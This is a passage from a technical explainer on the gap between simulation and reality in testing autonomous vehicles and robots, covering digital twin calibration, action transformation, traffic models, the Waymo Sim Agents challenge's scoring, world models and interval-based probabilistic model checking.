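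### A wing in the laboratory

Before the drone's simulated flight, Kapteyn and colleagues fitted its twin to a real wing in three stages. They first measured the wing's length and width, then hung weights of 250 to 1,000 grams near the tip and measured how far it bent. From eight such measurements, they estimated that the stiffness of the carbon fibre was 0.73% above the design value, having previously allowed for 5% in either direction. Finally, they pulled the tip 10 mm out of position, released it, and recorded the vibrations, repeating this five times.

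The real wing was 472 grams heavier than the model, which left out two small motors and an airspeed sensor. Kapteyn and colleagues divided the missing mass among these parts so that the model's first two vibration frequencies matched the measured ones as closely as possible.

The order of the stages helps because the experiments measure different properties. A wing vibrates faster if it is stiffer or lighter, so an engineer could not easily tell from vibrations alone which was the cause. Measuring the stiffness with hanging weights and the total mass with a scale first leaves much less to estimate from the vibrations.

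They also fitted two damping coefficients, which determine how quickly the vibrations die away, to two measured damping ratios. With two unknowns and two equations, the model is guaranteed to match both ratios exactly, so the match is not evidence that the damping model is right. To test it, they would have to predict the damping of a third kind of vibration and compare the prediction with a measurement.

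### When a parameter absorbs the model's mistake

So far, the fitting has assumed that the model would be correct if only its parameters were. The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a more cautious form of calibration in 2001. In simplified form,

$$y(x) = \eta(x,\theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $y(x)$ is a measurement under conditions $x$, $\eta(x,\theta)$ is the simulator's output with parameters $\theta$, and $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise. The additional term $\delta(x)$ is the discrepancy, the error that remains even with the best parameters.

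Braking gives a simple example. Suppose a simulator computes the stopping distance as $v^2/(2\mu g)$, with no delay between the command and the brakes. The real car has a friction coefficient of $\mu = 0.8$ and a delay of 0.2 seconds. At 50 km/h it travels 2.8 metres during the delay and 12.3 metres while braking, or 15.1 metres in all. An engineer who knows only this one distance, and who leaves out $\delta$, will conclude that $\mu$ is about 0.65. The calibrated simulator then agrees perfectly with the measurement, but only at that speed:

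| Speed | Real stopping distance | Simulator with $\mu$ fitted at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 4.5 m | 3.8 m |
| 50 km/h | 15.1 m | 15.1 m |
| 100 km/h | 54.7 m | 60.3 m |

In slow traffic, where most pedestrians are, the simulated car stops sooner than the real one would, so the test misses failures. On fast roads the simulated car stops too late, and the test reports failures that would not happen with the real car.

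Including $\delta$ makes the engineer's ignorance explicit but does not remove it. The measurement at 50 km/h fits $\mu = 0.65$ with no discrepancy, $\mu = 0.8$ with a discrepancy of 2.8 metres, and every combination in between. Any value of $\mu$ will fit any set of data if $\delta$ is unrestricted. Statisticians therefore restrict $\delta$ in advance, usually by assuming that it is fairly small and changes smoothly with the conditions. When there are few data, the fitted values depend largely on that assumption.

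Measuring at more speeds improves predictions between those speeds, even if $\mu$ remains uncertain. It helps less with predictions for a wet road, where friction falls but the delay stays the same, so an engineer needs to know how much of the 15.1 metres came from each. The best remedy is to time the brakes separately, just as Kapteyn and colleagues weighed the wing. They call handling model discrepancy a central part of the remaining challenge for digital twins.

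### Changing the action so that the simulator lands in the right place

Correcting a simulator's parameters isn't always possible, because the program may be closed or the error may come from something that has no parameter. Grounded action transformation leaves the simulator unchanged and modifies the actions sent to it. *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (Desai, Karnan and colleagues, 2020) explains the method and extends it to environments with random outcomes.

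The engineer first runs the same policy on the robot and in the simulator and records what happens. One neural network, $f_{\text{real}}$, learns from the robot's data to predict the next real state from the present state and action. Another, $f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}$, learns the reverse task for the simulator: given a state and the next state, it finds the action that leads from one to the other. Together they replace the agent's action $a$ with

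$$\hat a = f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}\big(s,\, f_{\text{real}}(s,a)\big).$$

For example, suppose pressing the brake pedal halfway slows the real car by 4 m/s every second and the simulated car by 5 m/s. If the simulated brakes respond in proportion to the pedal, the transformation changes a brake input of 0.5 to 0.4. The simulated car then slows down like the real one, although its brake model is still as inaccurate as before.

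The engineer trains the policy further in this corrected simulator, collects new data with the improved policy, and repeats the cycle. An earlier experiment used this method on the NAO, a small humanoid robot used in robot football competitions. The experiment produced the fastest known walk for that robot, more than 43% faster than the best hand-designed gait, which was its starting point.

The original version predicts a single next state. If a car stops in time in 95 cases out of 100 and slides in the other five, the corrected simulator will show it stopping every time. Training a policy there gives it no incentive to avoid the slide, and a test there would estimate the probability of a slide as zero. In the stochastic version, $f_{\text{real}}$ gives the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for each element of the next state. The program draws a next state from these distributions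 and then finds the action that leads to it.

Desai and colleagues first compared the original and stochastic methods on a grid where an agent must walk around a cliff to reach a goal. In the version of the grid that stood for reality, the agent sometimes moved in a random direction. The policy trained with the original method always took the shortest path, along the cliff's edge. The stochastic method produced better results at every level of randomness except the two extremes, where the methods performed equally because either none or all of the moves were random.

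They then put foam under the artificial turf of a robot football field, so that the force on the NAO's feet varied from step to step. The initial walk covered 14.7 cm per second and always ended in a fall. They ran the best policy from each method ten times after each of two rounds of correction:

| | Speed, round 1 | Falls, round 1 | Speed, round 2 | Falls, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 15.7 cm/s | 6 of 10 | 18.5 cm/s | 10 of 10 |
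| Stochastic method | 16.9 cm/s | 0 of 10 | 18.0 cm/s | 1 of 10 |

With the original method, the second round made the robot faster but made it fall every time. It had learned to lean forward, which worked in a simulator where each step had one predictable result. The difference between ten falls and one is too large to be chance.

This is good evidence that training with the stochastic correction produces a better walk, but weaker evidence that the corrected simulator would give the right probability of a fall, which a tester needs. One fall in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 39% at 95% confidence, and the experiment compared two policies rather than predicted and observed falls.

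Using a single normal distribution is also restrictive. Desai and colleagues point out that a mixture of several distributions might suit environments where the outcomes form separate groups. For example, a pedestrian may either stay on the kerb or walk into the road, and a single normal distribution would place many simulated pedestrians between those two positions. Action transformation has a further problem with pedestrians. It can only produce next states that the simulator can reach through the agent's own action, so changing the car's brake command cannot make a simulated pedestrian step out in that same instant.

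### Overriding the simulator's state

In *A Monte Carlo Approach to Closing the Reality Gap*, Lyons, Finocchiaro and colleagues (2020) change the simulated state directly. They record states, actions and next states in both the simulator and the real world, and estimate a set of transition probabilities for each from how often each transition occurs. They then draw pairs of runs from the same starting state, one run from each set of probabilities, and look for the point where the runs diverge. For each such point they store a correction, which consists of the region of states where it applies and a linear rule for the next state, fitted to the real data. When a later simulation enters that region, the program replaces the simulator's state with the corrected one.

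In a small example, a simulated robot travelled back and forth along a track. In the version that stood for reality, it sometimes met difficult ground that its designers had not expected. The method produced 23 distinct corrections from 1,000 missions. Control software redesigned in the corrected simulator did about 25% better in that simulator, and it also did better when it returned to the difficult ground.

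Lyons and colleagues also tested the method outdoors with a modified remote-controlled car. The car had to pass three points in a field within 39 seconds, and sometimes met a steep ramp that was missing from the simulation. They report that the corrections made the simulation behave more like the field, and that an improved control policy did better both in the corrected simulation and on the real car.

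This approach can move any object whose position the program can set in the simulator, including other road users. Its corrections apply only near recorded states. If the real car never drove over a ramp at high speed, the simulated car will cross that part of the field as if it were flat.

### Checking the twin against new measurements

A digital twin keeps receiving observations from the real system, so its operators can check continuously for a reality gap. Chen and colleagues therefore treat validation and drift detection, the search for signs that the real system has changed, as tasks that continue for as long as the twin is in use.

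The drone's twin includes a simple check. After each update, it computes the strain at all 24 gauges, subtracts these values from the readings, and divides the differences by the expected standard deviation of the sensor noise. The twin's noise setting was 125, but Kapteyn and colleagues simulated the noise with a standard deviation of 150. The scaled differences should therefore have an average absolute value of about 0.96, rather than the 0.80 expected if 125 were correct. Forty steps provide 960 readings, which is easily enough to detect this discrepancy.

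A twin can too easily match readings that were just used to adjust its state. Predicting each reading before it arrives is a harder check. The check most relevant to a tester is harder still. It is to start the twin from a recorded state, run it for the length of the planned test without new data, and compare the result with what really happened. Small errors that updates would otherwise have corrected then have time to build up.

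Checking a probability takes many such comparisons. Suppose the twin gives a region of the wing a 5% chance of getting worse in each turn, and the real chance is 10%. Over 100 turns, the expected number of times it gets worse is 5 according to the twin and 10 in reality. The smaller number varies by about 2 by chance, so 100 turns are just about enough to expose the error. By the same reasoning, checking the probability of a fatal crash would take hundreds of millions of miles. Operators can therefore check a twin's common transitions directly, but they have to rely on the model for rare ones.

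### Missing situations, old data and other people

The recordings also depend on the policy in use when they were made. The drone switches to gentle turns once the first region of its wing has lost 60% of its stiffness, so however often it flies, its operators will have no data on steep turns with a badly damaged wing. If they want to test a bolder policy, the twin must simulate those turns.

Varetti and colleagues fill such gaps in the bridge's twin by assuming that deterioration depends only on the action, not on the present damage. They can then pool the observations from all damage levels, which makes good use of scarce data. But if cracks grow faster once they are large, the pooled probabilities of deterioration will be too low for the states closest to collapse.

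The twin can also fall behind when the real system changes, because simple counting gives old and new observations equal weight. Suppose a camera has recorded the kerb for 100,000 seconds and the estimate of $p$ is 0.02 when a new school doubles the true value to 0.04. After another 10,000 seconds, the estimate has risen only to 0.022. Discarding old data lets the twin react faster, but leaves it with fewer observations and a larger sampling error. Varetti and colleagues leave both this kind of forgetting and abrupt changes in a system's behaviour to future work.

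Even a perfect twin of a car would supply only the car's contribution to $q$. The value of $p$ would still come from a traffic model. Cameras at a junction can supply $p$ for that junction, but the resulting twin represents a population, not individuals. Each update to the bridge's twin measures the same bridge, while most pedestrians cross the camera's view only once, too briefly to show whether they are patient. Counts taken before a driverless car arrives also describe only how people step out in front of human drivers.

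## Simulators learned from driving logs and video

A program can learn how other road users move and what a car's cameras see by training on recordings from companies' test fleets. A driving log lists the position of everything the test car detected, often ten times a second, and may include the raw camera and lidar data. Some simulators replay these logs unchanged, while the most ambitious use a neural network to generate every image the agent receives.

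### Replaying the log

Log replay involves no learning. The simulator takes a log and the policy under test. At each step, it moves the agent's car with an ordinary vehicle model and puts all other road users at their logged positions for that moment. The output is a new path for the agent through the recorded traffic.

Suppose the test car was recorded travelling at a steady 50 km/h with another car 15 metres behind it. In the replay, a more cautious policy brakes at 4 m/s² because someone is standing close to the kerb. The car behind keeps to its recorded path and hits the test car 2.7 seconds later. A real driver who braked equally hard within a second would have stopped just short of it, so the collision is a false alarm. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replayed road users seem much more aggressive than real ones because they cannot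 leave their recorded routes. They also find that simulated drivers that follow simple rules give way too readily.

Replay can also produce false confidence. For example, a driver in the log may have waited at a junction because the test car had already started to turn. In the replay, that driver waits whatever the agent does, so a hesitant agent gets through a gap that a real driver would not have left.

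These errors come from missing data. The bridge's twin learned its transition probabilities by counting, and the same method applied to logs, without any initial counts, gives

$$\hat P(s'|s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times a driver took action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ is how often $s'$ followed. If nobody ever braked hard in this state, both counts are zero and the data give no answer. A simulator that produces a next state anyway has to extrapolate from other states or other actions. Replay does this in the crudest way possible, by assuming that the other road users would have done the same after any action.

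Replay is still a good test of perception while the agent's car stays on its recorded path. But Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that even then, processing recorded observations differs from a new physical run.

### Traffic models trained on recorded trajectories

A learned traffic model replaces the recorded movements with generated ones. Its inputs are the recent positions of all road users, a map and usually the traffic signals. At each step, a neural network turns these inputs into a probability distribution over the road users' next movements, and the program samples from it. The new positions become part of the input for the next step. Engineers train the network to give the movements in the logs a high probability.

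*Hi-FLoop* (Fan and Han, 2026) describes a model that takes in one second of movement and generates the next eight. It plans one second ahead for every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, carries out only the first half-second, and then plans again from the new positions. Each eight-second run takes sixteen of these rounds.

The movements also have to fit together. If two drivers reach opposite ends of a narrow bridge, each might wait or go with equal probability, but drawing their decisions separately would send both onto the bridge in a quarter of the runs. Fan and Han's model therefore chooses one of eight futures for all road users at the start and keeps to it for the whole run. On 955 validation scenes, whichever of the eight futures ended closest to the recorded one was off by 2.05 metres on average. Choosing the best of the eight separately for each road user reduced the error to 0.88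 metres, but this figure overstates the model's accuracy because those movements might not be possible together.

Feeding a model its own output also compounds its errors. A small error in one car's position can change who has the right of way, and the other cars then respond to a situation that would not have arisen. The network ends up predicting from states unlike those in the logs, and its predictions get worse. This probably explains why a motion-prediction network tested by Montali and colleagues scored 0.575 for realism when it made new predictions twice a second, but 0.338 when it made them ten times a second. The practical maximum was 0.722. However, the slower schedule leaves the simulated drivers unable to respond to the agent for up to half a second.

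More logs of the same kind may not help with actions that drivers rarely take, because drivers choose their actions for reasons that the logs can omit. Suppose one in ten pedestrians at the kerb has a posture that shows they are about to cross. These pedestrians step out with probability 0.15 per second, and the others with probability 0.005. Human drivers notice the posture and slow down early, but the log contains only positions and speeds. A model trained on this log will predict that pedestrians step out with probability 0.15 per second in front of a car that has slowed and 0.005 in front of one that has not, even if slowing has no effect on what pedestrians do.

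A tester then uses the simulator to test an agent that never slows early. In the simulator, $p$ is 0.005 for this agent. On the road, the agent would meet both sorts of pedestrian, so $p$ would be about 0.02. The model therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of four, even though it reproduces the logs perfectly.

*AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) addresses part of this difficulty. It notes that a driver who slows before a blind junction is responding to obstacles that don't appear in a list of boxes and lane lines. Its traffic model uses lidar recordings in addition to these. One network predicts which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied, and another uses that prediction to generate movements. In scenes where obstacles hid much of the traffic from the recording car, AutoWorld's collision rate was 14.63%, compared with 58.01% for a model trained on trajectories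 alone. Lidar can detect obstacles such as a parked van, but it probably can't capture subtler cues such as a pedestrian's glance.

### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

Since 2023, Waymo has run a public comparison of such traffic models. It calls the simulated road users "sim agents". Each of the 44,920 test scenes includes a map, the traffic signals and about one second of recorded movement for up to 128 road users. Entrants must generate 32 different eight-second continuations of each scene, in steps of a tenth of a second.

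The rules require a simulator of the form

$$q(o_t \mid o_{<t}) = \pi(o_t^{\text{AV}} \mid o_{<t})\; q(o_t^{\text{env}} \mid o_{<t}),$$

where $o_t^{\text{AV}}$ is the position of the driverless car at step $t$, $o_t^{\text{env}}$ stands for the positions of everyone else, and $o_{<t}$ is everything up to the previous step, including the map. The factor $\pi$ is the car's policy. The other factor is the traffic model, which supplies the traffic's share of $P(s'|s,a)$. Neither depends on what the other draws in the same step, so a tester could in principle take out the entrant's policy and put in a new one. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the page with the current rules, gives this as the reason for the requirement.

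Each scene has only one recorded continuation, so nobody can compare the simulated distribution with the real one directly. The score instead measures how probable the recorded continuation is, judging by the simulated ones. For each road user, the evaluation program makes a histogram of a quantity such as speed from the 32 runs. At each step it looks up the share of the histogram, $p(x_t)$, in the bin that contains the recorded value $x_t$. Over $T$ steps, the score for that quantity is

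$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t)\right),$$

which is the geometric mean of the shares. A simulated car that always drives too fast puts few values in the right bins and scores badly. So does a simulator that repeats one future 32 times when the real driver did something else. Montali and colleagues found that varied runs from one model scored 11% higher than identical ones.

Even a perfect copy of the recording scores less than 1, because the histogram pools values from the whole run. For example, if a car spent four seconds at 5 m/s and four at 10 m/s, a perfect copy puts half of the values in each bin, so $p(x_t)$ is always 0.5 and the score is 0.5. Montali and colleagues chose this method so that a simulated driver could brake slightly earlier or later than the real one without a penalty. The drawback for testers is that a car that slows before a pedestrian steps out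 can get the same speed score as one that slows afterwards.

The final realism score is a weighted average over all scenes and ten quantities. Four of these are speed, acceleration and their equivalents for turning. Three more are the distance to the nearest road user, the time to a collision, and whether a collision occurs. The last three are the distance to the edge of the road, whether a road user leaves the road, and whether a vehicle runs a red light. Waymo added the red-light measure in 2025. In the 2023 version, collisions and road departures counted twice as much as the other quantities.

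According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but researchers can still submit results to the leaderboards. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues compiled a comparison in which their own model is narrowly in front. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) provides the two reference points for the 2025 version of the score:

| Simulator | Realism score |
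|---|---|
| Recorded continuation, copied | 0.8330 |
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 |
| Every road user keeps a constant speed and direction | 0.3985 |

The leading models score about 89% of the way from constant motion to a copy of the recording. The differences among them are too small to help a tester choose one.

### Why a high realism score is not enough

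The score can rank a simulator higher for underestimating the probability of rare events. In the kerb example, the real probability of a collision within ten seconds is 1.0%, and the flawed simulator's is 0.2%. Suppose the challenge consisted of such scenes, with one pedestrian in each. The collision score for each recording is the probability that the simulator assigns to what happened, which is no collision in 99% of recordings and a collision in the other 1%. A simulator with the right probability would average $0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.980$. The flawed simulator would score 0.988, and one in which collisions never happen would score 0.990, so the most accurate simulator would come last. Averaging the logarithms of the likelihoods over the scenes would put it first, but the challenge averages the likelihoods themselves.

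The differences are small, and 32 runs would rarely be enough to detect them. Even with the right collision probability, about 73% of 32-run sets would contain no collisions.

Montali and colleagues noticed that several entrants had deliberately reduced collisions, in one case by discarding simulated futures that contained them. They warn that this can also remove collisions that the driverless car caused, which makes the car look safer than it is. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the realism score as a training reward. A higher score after such training is weaker evidence of overall realism, because the training rewards only the quantities included in the score.

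A model with a higher realism score can also collide more often. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but a worse collision rate than agents that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves, which scored 0.725. Simulated traffic should crash as often as real drivers do, and neither a high realism score nor a low collision rate shows that it does.

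The challenge also omits anyone who enters the scene after the simulation starts, such as a child who runs out from behind a parked van. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) finds that this omission inflates interaction scores in long runs, because thinner traffic has fewer chances to collide. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the challenge mainly scores selected road users, and adds collision and violation rates for all moving road users.

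For testing an agent, the challenge's largest omission is that its score does not measure how traffic would respond to a car that behaved differently from the recorded one. The logs do not show what would have happened in that case. Entrants supply the driverless car's policy, and the challenge rewards it for imitating the recorded car. Montali and colleagues suggest running the entries with driving policies that the entrants do not control.

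Pourkeshavarz and colleagues did something similar with nuPlan, another collection of recorded traffic. When AutoWorld controlled every car, the collision rate was 8.14%. When a separate rule-based planner drove the agent's car, that car's rate of collision with others was 10.48%, and the rate among the simulated cars was 8.93%. The corresponding rates for Nexus, an earlier model, were 34.51% and 22.02%. AutoWorld can evidently simulate traffic around an unfamiliar driver without a large increase in collisions.

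These rates are nevertheless far too high to use as safety estimates. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or roughly one per ten million eight-second stretches at 25 miles per hour. Busy scenes and a poor planner could explain part of this roughly millionfold difference, but hardly all of it.

### Scenes reconstructed by neural rendering

Log replay and traffic models supply positions, but an agent that drives by camera also needs images, and recorded images are correct only along the recorded route. Neural rendering uses the recorded images to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions and compute views from other positions.

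The input is a set of images with the camera's position for each, often together with lidar measurements. A radiance field is a neural network that gives the density at each point in space and its colour from each viewing direction. Gaussian splatting describes the scene as a large number of soft, semi-transparent coloured blobs instead. To find the colour $C$ of a pixel, the program follows the line of sight into the scene and blends what lies along it:

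$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j).$$

Here $c_i$ and $\alpha_i$ are the colour and opacity of the $i$-th point or blob, and the product is the share of its light that gets past everything in front. An optimisation program adjusts the reconstruction until the computed images match the recorded ones. At each step of a test, the simulator takes the car's new position and produces new camera images. It still needs a vehicle model to compute how the car moves, and either a log or a traffic model to determine how other road users move. NVIDIA's AlpaSim, an open-source simulator released in 2025, uses reconstructed scenes in this way for closed-loop tests.

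The recorded images leave parts of the scene uncertain. Suppose they determine the direction of a road sign well but its distance poorly, and the reconstruction places it 33 metres away instead of 30. From the recorded position, the computed image matches the recorded one. From 3 metres to the side, nearly a lane's width, the sign appears 27 cm out of place. The far side of a parked van, which no camera recorded, may appear as smears or holes.

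The same missing-data problem arises here, except that the recordings lack views from some camera positions rather than the results of some actions. The simulator produces good images while the agent drives like the recorded car, but worse ones when it swerves, which is when its reaction matters most. The agent might brake for a smear in the image, or drive through a spot where a pedestrian stood behind a van but is missing from the reconstruction. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that real-world content does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests give the same verdict.

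### World models that generate camera and lidar data

A driving world model takes in recorded images and the agent's actions or planned path, and generates the sensor data that would follow. It can do this without a reconstructed scene. Waymo announced such a system, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* describes it as an adaptation of Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. The adapted version generates camera and lidar data, and engineers can control it through the car's actions, the layout of the road and traffic, or a written description.

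Waymo claims that the model can simulate situations its cars have never encountered, including a tornado and an elephant. It also claims that the model's images stay realistic on new routes, while those from Gaussian splats do not. The company published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement. If its logs contain no elephants, they can't be used to check whether the simulated elephant moves realistically.

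The figures that the Chinese carmaker Xpeng has given for its system, X World, also measure size rather than accuracy. According to the Dutch technology site Dutchcowboys, X World offers more than 500,000 scenarios and covers the equivalent of 30 million kilometres a day. At that rate, X World could cover the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation in 15 days, but covering that distance would not reduce the model error.

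Published measurements exist for BirdDreams, a research model that NVIDIA and the South Korean university KAIST built on OmniDreams, an earlier NVIDIA world model (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026). The original OmniDreams takes the future positions of other vehicles as an input, so if these come from a log, the vehicles cannot react to the agent. DriveArena instead gets the positions from a separate traffic model, and GAIA-4 can let some road users react while the rest of the scene follows the recording.

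BirdDreams predicts the traffic itself. From a single camera image, it generates a video of the view ahead and a simple overhead video in which coloured boxes represent the vehicles. Its training data included about 670 hours of driving. At each step, the program shifts and rotates the latest overhead image along the agent's planned path, which shows how the scene would change if everything else stood still. Two linked networks then gradually turn random noise into the next short stretch of both videos. The noise has the same role as $\xi$ in the formula for CARLA's next state, so a different seed can produce a different future.

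To measure how closely the car in the generated video follows its planned path, Seo and colleagues estimated its positions from the video and compared them with positions estimated from the real recording. On 200 clips, BirdDreams had an average error of 3.83 metres, compared with 5.88 metres for a version of OmniDreams and between 6.59 and 10.33 metres for four other models. An error of 3.83 metres is about the width of a traffic lane, though some of it may come from estimating positions from video. If most of it is real, an agent that stops before a crossing could receive images in which the car has rolled onto the crossing, and $q$ would be wrong even if the pedestrians behaved perfectly.

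Seo and colleagues also gave the model paths that the recorded car had not taken. In one example, a following car slows down after the agent cuts in front of it. No recording shows what that driver would have done, so the researchers asked 25 people to compare pairs of videos from BirdDreams and a version of OmniDreams that also had to predict the traffic. Both models received the same road map. Across 375 comparisons, participants found the traffic more realistic in BirdDreams 57% of the time and in OmniDreams 24% of the time, and the rest were ties. In 11% of the comparisons, they marked the BirdDreams video as missing a reaction, such as braking. They could mark a video this way only if they preferred the other one, so the real share with missing reactions may be higher.

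The participants judged whether a video looked plausible, not how often its events should happen. In another example, two runs of BirdDreams start from the same image and follow the same planned path, but only one ends in a collision. Both could be realistic, but a tester needs to know whether that collision should occur in one run out of two or one out of a thousand, and people can't tell that from watching a pair of videos.

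## Turning a simulator into an explicit table of transition probabilities

The equation for $f_n(s)$ requires the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ for every state, action and possible next state. CARLA and world models produce one next state at a time instead of listing these probabilities, so a tester has to estimate them by running the simulator many times and counting how often each next state occurs.

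With a table, the tester can use probabilistic model checking. This family of methods computes the probability, for every state in the table, that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, such as "no collision within ten seconds". Applying the equation for $f_n(s)$ is a simple example.

A table can also reduce the simulation needed when a failure is a chain of more common events. In the kerb simulator, the pedestrian steps out with probability 0.01 per second and the car then fails to stop with probability 0.02, so there are on average two collisions in every 10,000 seconds. Estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 96 collisions, or 480,000 simulated seconds. Estimating the two probabilities separately gives the same accuracy with about 19,000 seconds at the kerb and 9,600 emergency stops. This works only if the chance of stopping is the same every time the pedestrian steps out,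 so the table has to include everything that affects that chance.

### Counting what follows each cell

The tester first chooses the state variables. In a more detailed version of the kerb scene, these could be the car's distance from the pedestrian, its speed, and whether the pedestrian is on the kerb or on one of three strips of road. Distance and speed are continuous, so the tester divides them into cells. With 50 distance cells of 1 m, 30 speed cells of 0.5 m/s and four places for the pedestrian, the table has 6,000 states. With five levels of braking, it has 30,000 state-action pairs.

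For each pair, the tester places the simulated car somewhere in the cell, applies the action for one step, and records which cell the scene ends up in. The tester repeats this 1,000 times, then divides the count for each resulting cell by 1,000 to estimate its probability. The whole table takes 30 million steps. At a tenth of a second per step, that is 35 days of simulated time, or about eight hours on a hundred copies of the simulator, not counting time to reset the scene.

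The same division of counts gave no answer for driving logs when nobody had taken the action in question. A simulator that can start from any state can supply the missing cases. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of access from two weaker ones. Some simulators can only restart from a fixed initial state, so the tester has to steer each run towards the cells that still lack data. With a fixed collection of past transitions, such as a log, the tester can't gather more data.

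Sampling every action makes the table independent of the policy, so the tester can reuse it after retraining the agent. To test only one policy, the tester could sample just that policy's action in each state, which here would take a fifth of the work.

### What the cells hide

Suppose the car travels at 5 m/s, or half a metre per step. A car that starts at a random point in a one-metre cell has a 50% chance of reaching the next cell, so the table gives that transition a probability of 0.5. The simulated car moves exactly ten metres in 20 steps, but a car that follows the table moves one cell or stays put with equal probability at every step. After 20 steps, it has a 13% chance of being three or more cells too far along, which could put it where the pedestrian is.

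The simulated car moved deterministically, but the table introduced chance because it recorded the car's cell and not its position within the cell. A car that has just entered a cell needs two steps to cross it, but the table doesn't record when the car entered, so the next state no longer depends only on the current one.

Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* defines the condition under which a tester can treat each block of states as a single state and still get correct answers. The condition, called homogeneity, is that for each action, all states in the same block have the same probability of moving to each of the other blocks. One-metre cells fail this condition badly, because a car near the front of a cell is certain to leave it in the next step, while a car near the back is certain to stay.

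Ten-centimetre cells would reduce the false scatter to a tenth or less, but the table would have ten times as many states. Longer time steps also help because the car's position is rounded less often, but with one-second steps, the agent in the table could change its braking only once a second.

The table loses information by grouping states into cells and by omitting any variable the tester did not choose, such as brake temperature or the pedestrian's patience. To check for these losses, the tester can compare the table's ten-second failure probability with the one from complete runs of the original simulator. A large difference means the cells are too coarse or an important variable is missing. Close agreement shows only that the table is a good copy of the simulator.

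### How far the counts can be off

Even with perfect cells, 1,000 runs per pair leave a sampling error. A convenient measure of this error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let $\hat P$ be the estimated distribution, $P$ the simulator's true one, $k$ the number of possible next states and $n$ the number of runs. The Weissman bound, named after the information theorist Tsachy Weissman, states that

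$$\Pr\big[d(\hat P, P) \ge \varepsilon\big] \le (2^k - 2)\, e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance.

The bound comes from counting events, where an event is a set of next states, such as "the car is in one of these three cells". There are $2^k$ events, but the empty set and the full set can be ignored because their probabilities are always 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a single event's observed frequency exceeds its probability by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Adding this chance over the remaining $2^k - 2$ events gives the formula. Events that are less frequent than expected need no separate treatment, because their complements are then more frequent than expected.

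With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the error is at most 0.043 for two possible next states, 0.070 for ten and 0.137 for fifty. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) give this growth in error as a reason to estimate each transition probability separately. They recommend stronger methods for doing so, including the Clopper-Pearson (or "exact") interval.

The difference is large for rare events. If the pedestrian steps out 10 times in 1,000 simulated seconds, the Weissman bound allows any $p$ from 0 to 0.053, while the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.018. At the upper end of the exact interval, a count of ten or fewer has a probability of 2.5%, as does a count of ten or more at the lower end.

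If a pedestrian never steps out in 1,000 simulated seconds, the table will list the probability of that transition as zero, and model checking will treat the event as impossible. However, the exact 95% confidence interval for the probability per second extends up to 0.0037.

A table with thousands of entries also needs stricter intervals. If the tester calculated 30,000 intervals at 95% confidence, about 1,500 could be wrong. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all the pairs. This widens the intervals less than one might expect, because the error bound depends on the logarithm of that chance. With two possible next states, the bound rises from 0.043 to 0.084.

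Kueffner and colleagues found a subtler error in most earlier methods, which sample, compute intervals, and sample again if the intervals are too wide. A 95% confidence interval of this kind is valid only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. A tester who checks repeatedly and stops when the result looks good has many chances to stop when the interval is wrong. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously with the stated confidence. On a set of standard models, their method needed on average about 50 times fewer samples than the earlier method that had avoided the error.

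### Interval models and the worst case

A tester can put the intervals themselves into the table. *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) defines such an interval model as a set of ordinary Markov decision processes with the same states and actions, whose transition probabilities lie between given lower and upper limits. The intervals can represent uncertainty about a probability or variation among the states in one cell. For the car that crosses its cell in two steps, an interval representing variation among states would run from 0 to 1, which is correct but too wide to be useful.

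The failure probability then becomes a range. To find its upper end, the program imagines an adversary that chooses the most harmful probabilities the intervals allow:

$$f^{\max}_n(s) = \max_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, f^{\max}_{n-1}(s').$$

Here $P$ can be any probability distribution whose values lie within the intervals for state $s$ and action $\pi(s)$. As before, $f^{\max}_n(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is a failure state.

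The adversary does not have to try every distribution. It gives each next state its lower limit and then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state and filling each up to its upper limit. Take a car on a slippery bend:

| Next state | Interval | Risk of failure from there | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Drifting | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
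| Against the barrier | 0 to 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |

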